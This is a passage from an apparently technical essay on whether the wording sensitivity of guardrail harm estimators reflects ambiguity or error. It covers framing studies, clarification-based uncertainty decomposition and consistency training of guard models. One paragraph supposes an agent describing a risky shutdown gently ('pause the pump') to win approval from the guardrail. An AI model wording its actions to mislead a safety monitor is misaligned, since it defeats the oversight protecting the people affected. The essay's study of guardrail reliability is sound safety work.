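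The wording of a harm query could carry this kind of information. An engineer worried about the pump may ask whether the shutdown will "cause harm", while a confident colleague asks whether everyone will "be fine". An estimator that had learned this pattern could reasonably give the worried engineer a higher probability of harm. In the dice experiment, changing the report from white to black multiplied the odds that black was the rarer colour by about 8.7. An effect that strong would raise a harm estimate from 0.01 to 0.08. To justify the switching estimator's rise from 0.01 to 0.21 on a single reading, the wording would have to multiply the odds by 26, which is implausible for wordings 1 and 3 because they differ only in grammar.

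Bermúdez (2022), in *Rational framing effects*, gives a different argument for responding to descriptions. He argues that some frames merely prime a response, but others draw attention to particular aspects of a complicated decision. Someone who considers the decision under two such frames may have good reasons on each side. In a reply, *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie connect the issue to incomplete preferences, which leave a person with no settled ranking of the options. They also argue that a listener may be drawing a sensible inference from simple frames, where Bermúdez sees only priming.

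This defence applies better to choices than to probabilities. Describing the shutdown as a repair or as an outage may change how much the town should mind it, but it doesn't change how likely anyone is to be injured. Rewording could affect the weights on the readings if the operator hasn't decided whether lost trade counts as harm and the word "damage" leads the operator to decide that it does, but then the question has changed. *On glasses half full or half empty* makes a related point, that we can judge whether human choices are rational only after interpreting the options rationally.

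### Forbidding and not allowing

A famous survey experiment shows how hard it is to find equivalent questions. In a study published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, by Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, reports that 62% would not allow the speeches but only 46% would forbid them. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* gives the figures as 75% and 54%, apparently leaving out people with no opinion. When Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,292 people in 36 samples, the difference was significant in 35 of them. The standardized effect was 1.96, about three times the original 0.65.

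Explanations of the difference have different implications for equivalence. Rugg, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, thought that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. Frankovic suggests that "allow" may imply approval. If it does, the questions fail mutual entailment, because a government can withhold approval from a speech without banning it. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* reports experiments in which people held similar attitudes whichever verb they heard, but translated those attitudes into "yes" and "no" differently. On that account, the difference arises when people choose an answer and is weak evidence of what they think of the speeches. An estimator could have the same fault if it judged the pump's risk consistently but converted that judgement into a number differently for each wording.

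Replacing "forbid" with "not allow" can change the answers on one topic and not on another. In American surveys from 1989, 19% of people would forbid marriages between black and white people and 32% would not allow them, but for a speech by an admitted communist the figures were 34% and 35%. The effect of a rewording can also depend on who is asked. In 1974, asking Americans whether to allow an opponent of religion "the freedom to speak", instead of "to speak", raised approval from 65.8% to 71.7%. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated this experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries and found the effect in only five, including the United States. They concluded that it appears where people particularly value freedom.

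A tester therefore can't confirm from the wording alone that two harm queries are equivalent. The weights depend on the topic and on who is asking, so a list of approved synonyms that works for questions about traffic may not work for questions about water.

### Queries that come from a template

A question's wording is evidence about the situation only if someone chose the words in light of what they knew. A guardrail's query often comes from a template, such as "Will [action] cause harm?", which the operator wrote before the agent proposed anything. The template is the same for harmless and dangerous actions, so its wording is no evidence about whether a particular action is dangerous. It may still show what the operator meant by "harm", but that meaning should stay the same for every action.

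An estimator's input may not show that the query came from a template. People in framing experiments are in a similar position, because researchers usually assign the wordings at random. Their inferences from the wording can be reasonable given what they know, even though the wording carries no information. The same defense could apply to an estimator that treats a template as a worried engineer's question, but the guardrail's decision would still rest on evidence that does not exist. The operator can remove this defense by stating in the context that software generated the query. Any remaining sensitivity to the template's wording would then be hard to defend as inference from a speaker's choice.

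If the agent writes the description of the action, its choice of words can be evidence of risk. An agent that wants approval might write "pause the pump" when it plans to shut the pump off. If agents choose gentler words more often when an action is risky, a good estimator should give a higher probability of harm when it reads "pause". Some spread across the agent's descriptions could then be correct, but only where the gentler descriptions get the higher estimates. An estimator that gives a lower probability because the description sounds gentler is making an error that the agent can exploit.

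### How much of the spread counts as error

The standard for judging whether rewordings are equivalent sets the minimum spread that a tester must attribute to error. Because each estimate is an ideal answer plus an error, the spread in the errors must be at least the observed spread minus the spread in the ideal answers. Suppose a tester observes a spread of 0.19 across pump queries whose wording carries no evidence about the pump. The table applies the weights invented earlier to this case.

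| Standard | Wordings accepted, besides "cause harm" | Spread in ideal answers | Spread that must be error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning | "result in harm", "anyone to be harmed", "hurt anyone", "do damage" | 0.16 | At least 0.03 |
| Mutual entailment | "result in harm", "anyone to be harmed" | 0.04 | At least 0.15 |
| Equal weights | "result in harm" | 0 | At least 0.19 |

The first two rows could look quite different with other weights. Mutual entailment does not limit how far the weights can shift, so in principle the ideal answers could differ by as much as 0.20, and none of the observed spread would have to be error. We can be sure that all of the spread is error only if the weights are equal.

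The experiments on judges and guard models differ in how close they come to that standard. The paraphrases in the guard-model study had to pass only a similarity filter. Subasic and colleagues had annotators give their paraphrases only a general score for describing the same task. Weng and colleagues came closest to equal weights, because their annotators checked each reworded policy point by point. The verdict changes they found are therefore better evidence of error than the much higher flip rates for confidently unsafe responses.

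## How to tell ambiguity from estimator error

A careful check of the paraphrases can show that a spread in estimates is error without showing what caused it. The cause matters because defining "harm" would fix an estimator that switches between meanings of the word, while an estimator that gives inconsistent estimates for a precise question needs better training. A tester can look for the cause by repeating the same wording, specifying a meaning, or comparing the estimates with people's answers or other models' estimates. Researchers developed most of these tests on factual questions that already had lists of acceptable answers.

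### Repeating the same wording

Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same query can get different answers. A tester who tries each wording only once can't separate this sampling noise from wording sensitivity. Suppose an estimator's answers vary around 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.09, whatever the wording. One answer to each of four wordings would have an average spread of about 0.19, the same as the scattered estimator's. Averaging 25 answers to each wording would cut this to about 0.04.

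Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, measured several kinds of variation separately. For sampling noise, they asked a model the same question five times. For wording, they asked five paraphrases once each, with random sampling turned off. They also trained five slightly different copies of the model and compared their answers. In each case they grouped answers with the same meaning, calculated the entropy across the groups, and checked how well it predicted wrong answers. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

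| What varied | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Gemma 3 27B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, mathematics | Gemma 3 27B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.731 | 0.636 | 0.533 | 0.383 |
| Wording | 0.705 | 0.761 | 0.518 | 0.334 |
| Copy of the model | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.598 | 0.500 |

Taparia and colleagues call variation across wordings "input ambiguity" and suggest asking the user for clarification when it is high. But a tester still has to find out whether the variation comes from ambiguity or from estimator error. One of their examples is a question about which Lloyd Webber musical had its American premiere on 10 December 1993. The question specifies the composer, the country and the date, yet its "ambiguity" score is 0.72. The model probably didn't know the answer. Wording variation also predicts wrong answers to trivia questions, which fits estimator error at least as well as ambiguity. In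 mathematics, though, Gemma's wrong answers tended to vary less across wordings than its right ones.

Repetition separates noise from wording effects only if ambiguity doesn't produce noise. An estimator that used a randomly chosen reading on each run would return 0.01 for wording 1 half the time and 0.21 the other half. The test would count all of this variation as sampling noise, even though an ambiguous word caused it. Taparia and colleagues accept that ambiguous prompts can increase sampling variation, and they don't treat their three scores as parts of a total. By contrast, the switching estimator returns 0.01 every time for wording 1, so repetition shows no noise. Repeated runs therefore provide a background rate to subtract, as Weng and colleagues did with safety judges, but they don't explain the remaining variation.

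### Naming a reading

The clarification test comes from Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. The older way to separate sources of uncertainty was to train several models and see where they disagreed, which is expensive for large language models. Hou and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the question. A language model first writes several clarifications. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might be "This country refers to the US." The model under test answers each clarified question several times, and the researchers average the resulting distributions. The uncertainty in that average then has two parts:

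*H*(*q*(*Y* | *X*)) = *I*(*Y*; *C* | *X*) + E[*H*(*q*(*Y* | *X*, *C*))].

Here *X* is the question, *C* a clarification, *Y* the answer, *q* the model's distribution of answers, and *H* the entropy. The first term on the right, the mutual information, measures how much the distribution of answers differs between clarifications, and is zero if they all give the same distribution. The second is the average uncertainty that remains after clarification.

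For an ideal estimator, the pump figures of 0.01 and 0.21 have an average of 0.11, and the formula gives

0.500 bits = 0.089 bits + 0.411 bits.

Specifying which reading is meant would therefore remove about 18% of the uncertainty. Hou and colleagues treat the second term as uncertainty that better training could remove, which assumes that ambiguity is the only other source of uncertainty. That is reasonable for questions about presidents but not for the pump, where even an ideal estimator would have 0.411 bits left. For harm queries, the second term includes both chance in the world and uncertainty that better training could remove.

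The formula also leaves out the model's answer to the original question. The total on the left is the entropy of the averaged answers to the clarified questions, so an estimator could give the unclarified pump query 0.90 without changing any of the three terms. A tester has to compare the original answer with that average separately.

To run the test on the pump, the tester specifies in each of the four wordings that "harm" means physical injury. The right answer is now 0.01.

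| Estimator | Estimates before | Spread before | Estimates once reading A is named | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 0.01, 0.01, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 |
| Steady | 0.11, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 | 0 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 |
| Scattered | 0.02, 0.07, 0.14, 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.06, 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Narrow | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 |

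The switching and scattered estimators, whose original spreads were almost equal, are now easy to tell apart. The switching estimator's spread disappears, so the choice of reading caused it. The scattered estimator's answers to a question about injuries still have a spread of 0.09, which is unrelated to whether lost trade counts as harm.

Ambiguity explains little of the other 0.10 of the scattered estimator's original spread. Most of that 0.10 disappeared because the average estimate fell after clarification, and probabilities have less room to differ when they are close to zero. Before clarification, the odds of harm at the estimator's highest estimate were 13 times the odds at its lowest. Afterwards they were still 11 times as high, so clarification hardly reduced the spread in odds. A tester should therefore compare log-odds as well as probabilities.

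The narrow estimator passes because its estimates did not vary even before the query was clarified. To catch its error, the tester must also specify reading B and compare the original estimate with the average of the clarified estimates. If the estimator correctly gives 0.21 for a query about material loss that omits the word "harm", that average is 0.11, compared with its original estimate of 0.01.

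### How well clarification finds ambiguous questions

Hou and colleagues tested their method on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of search-engine questions labeled for whether they have several plausible answers. They sampled ten answers from GPT-3.5 each time. Disagreement between clarifications written by GPT-4 ranked a random ambiguous question above a random unambiguous one 71.7% of the time. The rate was close to chance when they instead varied the worked examples in the prompt (53.6%) or used the entropy of the answers to the original question (54.9%). On instructions that the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, the clarification method reached 81.3%.

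Replacing GPT-4's clarifications with the dataset's own raised the figure from 71.7% to 89.8%. Finding the readings therefore accounts for much more of the difficulty than measuring disagreement between them.

A fall in uncertainty after clarification is weaker evidence of ambiguity than it seems, because clarification can also reduce uncertainty attributed to a gap in knowledge. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) selected questions on which a model's ten answers varied widely. A second model read the answers and labelled the source of the variation as an ambiguous question, a knowledge gap, or both. The researchers then clarified every question and measured the uncertainty again. On AmbigQA, uncertainty fell by 37% and 42% for the two models tested when the label was ambiguity, and by 24% and 30% when it was a knowledge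 gap. For one model on a set of elementary science questions, the falls were closer, at 28% for ambiguity and 24% for knowledge gaps.

Some of the labels were probably wrong, and a clarification can contain facts that help a model with a question that was already clear. Ten answers also give only a rough measure of uncertainty, so questions chosen for high scores would tend to score lower the second time even if nobody changed them. A tester needs a control, such as adding an irrelevant sentence to the pump query, and should attribute to ambiguity only the fall in uncertainty beyond the control's that comes from stating which reading is meant.

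The clarification must also resolve an ambiguity in the question rather than just rephrase it. Hou and colleagues used rephrased questions instead of clarified ones in an experiment on whether total uncertainty predicts mistakes, which was fine because they needed only the total. If a tester used rephrased questions to split the total into its parts, every effect of rewording would count as ambiguity, as it does in the measure used by Taparia and colleagues.

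### World ambiguity and model ambiguity

In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) set out three conditions for clarifications. A clarification must have a single answer that is also a valid answer to the original question. Clarifications with the same answer count as one, however they are worded. If every valid answer has at least one clarification, then valid answers and groups of clarifications match one to one.

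They also distinguish world ambiguity, the number of valid answers to a question, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers that a particular model has learned. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has a world ambiguity of two, because Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model that has learned only about the later film has a model ambiguity of one and will output Johansson under every wording. Larger models had generally learned more of the answers, but even the strongest had not learned many of them. A spread of zero can therefore mean that a question is clear, that the model has averaged over the readings, or that it has learned only one of them.

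Tang and colleagues estimate model ambiguity with a cycle of prompts. They ask a model several times to list all plausible answers. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that would make the answer correct, then answers that question several times. An answer stays on the list if the model gives it again often enough. On 100 carefully checked questions, mostly from AmbigQA, the final list from GPT-5.4-mini scored 74 out of 100 for agreement with the answers the model was known to have, compared with 64 for an adapted version of the method of Hou and colleagues. With the larger GPT-5.5, the cycle scored 69 and the adapted method scored 78. The cycle had the best score in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset.

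A version of the cycle could work for the pump. The tester would take the estimate of 0.21, ask the estimator which meaning of "harm" makes it right, and repeat the query with that meaning specified. The switching estimator should name material loss and return to 0.21. The scattered estimator would have trouble finding a meaning that fits 0.14, though it might invent one. A consistent mistake would pass the test, because an estimator that wrongly put the chance of injury at 0.10 would name injury and return to 0.10 every time. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for factual errors.

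These definitions fit harm queries less well. Once clarified, a question about a film has one certain answer, but a question about the pump has only a probability until the shutdown is over. Because the final answer is "yes" or "no", world ambiguity cannot exceed two, even for a query with sixteen readings. If nothing goes wrong during the shutdown, the answer is "no" on every reading, so world ambiguity is one even though the word "harm" is as unclear as before.

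Asking the estimator whether a query is ambiguous is not a reliable test. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tried it with ten models and 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. Most models recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous questions, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When the researchers simply asked the questions, nearly every response contained an answer, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. So when an estimator returns a number without comment, that isn't evidence that it found only one reading.

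### Comparing the spread with human disagreement

If a model's estimates vary most on queries that people also disagree about, ambiguity is a plausible cause of both. If they vary on queries that people agree about, estimator error is more likely. In the study by Subasic and colleagues, the ten annotators agreed with one another far more than the model judges did, which is evidence of estimator error.

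The comparison assumes that people give steady answers, and on questions about harm they often don't. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026) examined ratings from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. They found three pairs of requests they considered equivalent and compared the two scores each rater gave within a pair. Across 281 comparisons, the scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

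The 16.7% is probably too high as a measure of wording sensitivity. The reactor requests were not strict paraphrases, since one asked how to increase reactivity rapidly and the other how to maximize power output, which sounds more like ordinary engineering. Also, no one in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so sampling noise can't be estimated and subtracted. In another dataset with repeats, one person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. However, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores in a small follow-up survey with minimal wording changes.

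These results don't justify the same variation in a model's estimates, but they make human disagreement harder to use as a benchmark. Suppose 100 residents answer all four pump queries. If half say 1% every time and half say 21% every time, each resident has a settled meaning of "harm", but the residents are split between two meanings. If every resident instead says 1% to two of the wordings and 21% to the other two, the wording is changing their answers. A survey that showed each resident only one wording could produce the same mix of answers in both cases. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a consistency check misses the first kind of disagreement because each rater is perfectly consistent. They suggest interviewing raters about what they took the question to mean.

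The choice of raters can also bias the standard a model is tested against. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests, so a tester who kept all the raters would compare the model with a more lenient standard.

Even when people and models are equally sensitive, they may be sensitive to different things. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave moral dilemmas to 22 models and a subset of the dilemmas to 132 people. They added details known to influence moral judgement. For example, someone asked to smuggle medicine for a stranger might instead be asked to do it for a family member. These changes alter the situation, not just the wording. The researchers averaged over three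 forms of each question, both orders of the options and ten repetitions to keep wording effects out of the results.

People and nearly all the models became more willing to break a moral rule. People responded most to a family connection, which raised their preference for breaking the rule by 12 percentage points, and least to a reminder of the good consequences, which raised it by 8. Most models responded most to the consequences. Agreement with people on the original dilemmas also didn't imply similar shifts. One model agreed with people on only 35% of the dilemmas, yet its shifts were closer to theirs than the shifts of many models that agreed more often. A similar average spread in people and models would therefore be weak evidence of a shared cause. The tester would need to find that people and models both shift on the same queries, and preferably in response to the same wordings.

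### Comparing the spread across models

The last test is to give the query to several models. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating groups of classifiers, follows the standard interpretation that uncertainty is in the data if every model is individually unsure, and comes from missing information if each model is confident but they disagree.

The arithmetic of the clarification test also works for models, but the labels are swapped. If one model gives the pump 0.01 and another gives 0.21, their disagreement is again 0.089 bits, but it now counts as missing knowledge instead of ambiguity. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that whether disagreement between models counts as missing knowledge depends on how the operator intends to use them. If the operator will deploy one of the models but doesn't yet know which, their disagreement is uncertainty about that choice. If the operator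 will always deploy their average, there is no such choice, and all 0.500 bits of the total uncertainty count as uncertainty in the data.

For a harm query, the standard interpretation works only if each model averages over the readings, as the mixture view says it should. If each model instead uses a single reading, half of them might estimate injury and the other half material loss. Their estimates would then differ entirely because of the word "harm", even if every model had perfect information about the town. A tester can check for this by specifying reading A for all the models and seeing whether their estimates converge on 0.01.

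Comparing an estimator with other models is most useful when the estimator seems confident. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of cases in which a model's own answers suggested the least uncertainty. Even in these cases, the model disagreed with other models significantly more when its answer was wrong. The difference was smaller when the model was already unsure. A second model might therefore expose the error in the narrow estimator's steady 0.01, which repetition and rewording both miss, unless the second model had learned the same narrow meaning from the same texts.

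Human labels can provide evidence of ambiguity that a group of models lacks. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studies classifiers that reason through concepts people can understand. It reports a correlation of 0.287 between model disagreement and errors, and of 0.785 between a separate measure of ambiguity and ambiguity in the data. The second correlation is less impressive than it looks because the method uses annotators' labels to estimate ambiguity.

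### When every wording gets the same wrong answer

In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) asked seven language models whether sentences from medical abstracts described a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship, and tested five paraphrases of each sentence. For 60–75% of the sentences, depending on the model, the answers were mostly the same and mostly wrong. The researchers took this as a sign that the sentences were inherently ambiguous, whereas most others who use paraphrases to detect ambiguity look for answers that change.

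Many of the misclassified sentences contained hedges such as "may influence", and a reader could reasonably label such a claim as either a conditional cause or a correlation. If the answer key allows only one label, a model that consistently chooses the other will look consistently wrong. The fault would then lie in the key, as it does when raters find two answers acceptable but are forced to choose one.

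But the models' accuracy makes error a much simpler explanation. It ranged from 17.5% to 32.8%, and guessing among four options would give 25%. A model that always answered "correlation" would be perfectly consistent but wrong about 66% of the time, because only 489 of the 1,434 sentences in the original dataset have that label. Always answering "no relationship" would be wrong 58% of the time, and always answering "direct cause" 84%. A preference for one label could therefore produce figures like those reported, even if every sentence were clear. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues' overall conclusion that the models lack causal understanding also fits error better than ambiguity.

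In the pump example, their rule would treat an estimator giving 0.90 to all four wordings as evidence that the query was ambiguous. The query is ambiguous, but the estimator's mistake isn't evidence of that. To support their interpretation, they would need to find that careful human readers disagree about the same sentences.

### Whether knowing about ambiguity helps to predict errors

An operator may care more about whether to trust an estimate than about what caused its spread. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, examined whether information about ambiguity helps predict errors. In one example, a model was asked how many levels there are in Pac-Man. The answer could be 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. The model's answer was acceptable, but a predictor that used only the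 variety of the model's answers estimated a 73.8% chance of error. A predictor that also used information about ambiguity estimated a chance of almost zero.

The researchers tested five models with six measures of uncertainty. They trained small networks to predict which answers were wrong, with and without information about whether the question was ambiguous. That information came either from the dataset's labels or from a classifier that predicted them. The table gives some results for Qwen3-14B. The score measures how well the predictions identify answers to reject, from 0 for random rejection to 1 for perfect rejection.

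| Questions | Uncertainty measures | No ambiguity information | Guessed ambiguity | Dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Entropy of answers | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA | All six | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA | Entropy of answers | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA | All six | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Ambiguity information clearly helped when the predictor had only one measure of uncertainty. With all six measures, the dataset's labels added just 0.020 on AmbigQA and 0.001 on TriviaQA. Oddly, the classifier's guesses helped more than the real labels in three of the four rows. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability of ambiguity is more informative than a yes-or-no label. Another possible explanation is that the classifier, which learned from measures of the model's uncertainty, detected difficult questions as well as ambiguous ones. The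 researchers also chose their settings on the same questions they used for these results, which may have inflated the scores somewhat.

Their third dataset is the closest in form to harm queries, because its questions have yes-or-no answers and the ambiguity comes from conflicting evidence. With all six measures, the dataset's labels raised the score from 0.499 to 0.967, largely because of how answers were marked. The answer key accepted both "yes" and "no" for ambiguous questions, so no model could get one wrong. A guardrail marked this way would be counted as correct about the pump whichever answer it gave.

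### From factual questions to harm

The detection rates for the clarification test, the answer-clarification-answer cycle and the gains in error prediction all come from questions with known answers, mostly from AmbigQA, whose annotators searched an encyclopedia and listed the answers. There is no such list for "Will this cause harm?" Hou and colleagues' result rose from 71.7% to 89.8% when they used the dataset's own clarifications, which gives some idea of how much a tester loses without a list. The loss is probably greater for harm, because people can dispute whether a proposed reading belongs on the list.

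The logic of the clarification test generalizes better than its numbers, because a tester can compare estimates without knowing the right answer. The difficulty is making the query precise enough. With the earlier figures of 0.01 for injuries without blisters and 0.31 with them, an estimator that gave a 30% weight to including blisters would answer 0.10, which is the scattered estimator's highest figure after clarification. Someone could therefore argue that the scattered estimator's remaining spread reflects vagueness about which injuries count. To check this, the tester can also specify a cut-off for what counts as an injury. If the spread persists, uncertainty about meaning is no longer a plausible cause.

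A tester who has no list of readings can still use negation to check for inconsistency. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) tests models on moral dilemmas with pairs of opposite proposals instead of paraphrases, because the logical relation between a proposal and its negation is known. For the pump, the probabilities of "The shutdown will cause harm" and "The shutdown will not cause harm" should add up to 1 under reading A, reading B or any fixed mixture of the two. A switching estimator that took the first sentence to be about injury and the second to be about material loss would give 0.01 and 0.79, which add up to 0.80. The missing 0.20 proves that the estimates are inconsistent, provided that "not" leaves the weights on the readings unchanged. To find out whether the estimator changed its reading or misjudged the risk, the tester would still have to specify what "harm" means.

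## Whether consistency training removes error or hides ambiguity

Finding out why an estimator's scores vary with wording takes many extra queries, and people may still dispute the result. An operator could instead use consistency training, which teaches the estimator to give every wording the same score. This usually requires no correct answers, because the training signal comes from the model's own outputs for a set of paraphrases. If the training works, the scores vary less, whatever caused the variation. Whether they also become more accurate depends on which score the model learns to repeat.

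Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train for consistency directly. Ordinary training grades each answer separately, so it can't detect a fault that appears only when someone compares two answers. Their examples of such faults include sensitivity to paraphrase and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

### One target for every wording

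The method that Pinneri and Louizos used on guard models starts with a set of paraphrases of one response. The guard model scores each paraphrase, and a rule turns the scores into a single target, *p̂*. Training then adjusts a small number of added weights to reduce the average distance between the scores and the target,

(1/*n*) Σ |*pᵢ* − *p̂*|.

This loss is zero whenever all the scores in a set are equal, whether they are all 0.01, all 0.11 or all 0.90. The accuracy of the result therefore depends heavily on how the target is set. Pinneri and Louizos compared using the mean of the scores, the median, and a rule they call skew-aware. The skew-aware rule converts the scores to log-odds and checks whether a few lie far from the rest. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the others, it sets the target at about the 25th percentile, close to the less safe majority. If a few look much less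 safe, it uses about the 75th percentile. For roughly symmetric scores it uses about the 40th, which leans slightly towards caution.

The scattered estimator gave the pump wordings 0.02, 0.07, 0.14 and 0.21. Training towards either the mean (0.11) or the median (0.105) would remove the whole spread and leave the estimates at or near the mixture estimate. The skew-aware rule uses safety scores (here, 1 minus the harm estimates), which are mildly skewed towards "safe". If the skew is large enough to count, the target is a harm estimate of about 0.156 and the guardrail blocks the shutdown; otherwise, the target is about 0.12 and the guardrail allows it.

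Strict paraphrases share an ideal answer, so replacing every estimate with the mean estimate lowers the average squared error by exactly the variance across wordings. The median and the skew-aware target don't guarantee this reduction.

Other methods choose the target differently. *Flip-Flop Consistency*, by Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), treats the majority answer across wordings as the correct label. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes methods that train a model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to a clean one, by matching either its outputs or its internal states. For the pump, the second approach would mean choosing one wording and copying its answer to the rest.

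The table shows all five rules applied to the pump. In the last column, the switching estimator takes "harm" to mean injury in three of the four wordings, so its starting estimates are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.21.

| Target | Scattered | Switching | Switching, three wordings on injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Median | 0.105 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Skew-aware | 0.12 or 0.156 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
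| Answer to wording 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Majority answer, yes or no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training to any of these figures would produce a perfectly consistent estimator. The figures at 0.11 keep the ambiguity because they still give weight to both readings, while those at 0.01 hide it because the bakery's losses no longer affect the answer. In the last column, the median and the skew-aware rule both ignore the one estimate based on material loss, treating it as an outlier. The skew-aware rule is meant to guard against a few paraphrases that look too safe, but here the estimate it ignores is the one that indicates harm. All four estimates differed from the mixture estimate by 0.10 before training, and they still would afterwards.

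The majority rule does worst here because a yes-or-no label can't represent a probability. All the pump estimates are below 0.5, so the majority answer is "no" and training pushes the probability of harm towards 0. Hejabi and colleagues designed the method for questions with one right answer, where a model is more likely to repeat the right answer across wordings than a wrong one. On 11 datasets, the method raised agreement by 11.62% on average and the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 8.94%. It also skips items with no strict majority, so if the labels were "allow" and "block", it would not change the original switching estimator, whose verdicts split two against two.

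### What training did to guard models

The table gives Pinneri and Louizos's results with the skew-aware target. Accuracy and calibration error are measured on BeaverTails, a benchmark of chatbot responses that people labelled for safety. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Guard model | Average flip rate (%) | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
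|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 44.5 → 24.7 | 72.5 → 74.5 | 0.256 → 0.183 |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 50.9 → 18.2 | 68.7 → 72.0 | 0.283 → 0.185 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9 → 9.1 | 80.8 → 82.9 | 0.087 → 0.127 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4 → 15.2 | 79.9 → 79.8 | 0.047 → 0.089 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 → 15.7 | 47.7 → 49.1 | 0.483 → 0.444 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 → 6.5 | 48.0 → 49.1 | 0.483 → 0.423 |

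The accuracy figures are the best evidence that training removed error. The models never saw the human labels during training, yet five of the six agreed with them more often afterwards. The flip rates are less reliable because each is an unweighted average of three bins, one of which may hold very few responses. A low flip rate also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the smaller version of ShieldGemma hardly ever flips after training but is still wrong about half the time.

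Pinneri and Louizos report that calibration error fell by up to 40%. In their detailed figures, it fell by 35% and 28% for the two LLaMA Guard models and by about 10% for ShieldGemma, but rose by 46% for the larger Granite Guardian and nearly doubled for the smaller one. When they applied temperature scaling to the trained Granite models, the best correction made the scores more extreme, so training had left the models underconfident. Pulling scores together probably makes a guard model less confident in general. That would help LLaMA Guard, which was overconfident, and harm Granite Guardian, which was already well calibrated.

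The mean target reduced flips more than the skew-aware target but made the models less accurate. Among the larger models, it cut the flip rate for ambiguous scores to 13.8%, compared with 28.7% for the skew-aware target. Accuracy fell by 0.7%, whereas the skew-aware target raised it by 2.75%. Pinneri and Louizos found that the mean reduced flips partly by pushing scores towards "safe", which for some models left no responses in the confidently unsafe bin. A model can therefore have a low flip rate because it labels nearly every response safe, including harmful ones.

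This is consistent with the mean's mathematical advantage, which applies only to strict paraphrases in the training set. If a model-written paraphrase softens an offensive response, its higher safety score raises the mean for the whole set of paraphrases. The guard model may then score responses outside the training set more leniently too.

### Unseen styles

Pinneri and Louizos also tested the trained models on paraphrases in styles absent from training, such as Shakespearean English and pirate talk. Flip rates fell in all six models for responses confidently rated unsafe. For responses confidently rated safe, they rose in three: from 6.47% to 10.04% for LLaMA Guard 8B, from 13.26% to 17.04% for LLaMA Guard 1B, and from 18.90% to 26.85% for Granite Guardian 8B. The researchers conclude that the gains generalize, but half the models got worse on the responses that matter most to an operator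 worried about blocking harmless text. The comparison is also rough, because each model's own scores determine which responses count as confidently safe or unsafe, and training changes those scores.

Two of the published examples show effects that a flip rate would miss. After training, LLaMA Guard 8B scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.12, and its score for "Prevent any unauthorized access" fell from 0.90 to 0.44, which changed the verdict from safe to unsafe. The two sentences differ in meaning, so the original 0.90 may well have been right, and training may have weakened a correct distinction. In the other example, two versions of a dismissive remark about women and computer science scored 0.94 and 0.90 before training and 0.44 and 0.40 afterwards. The verdict on both versions changed, although the gap between their scores stayed at 0.04.

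### Consistent and wrong

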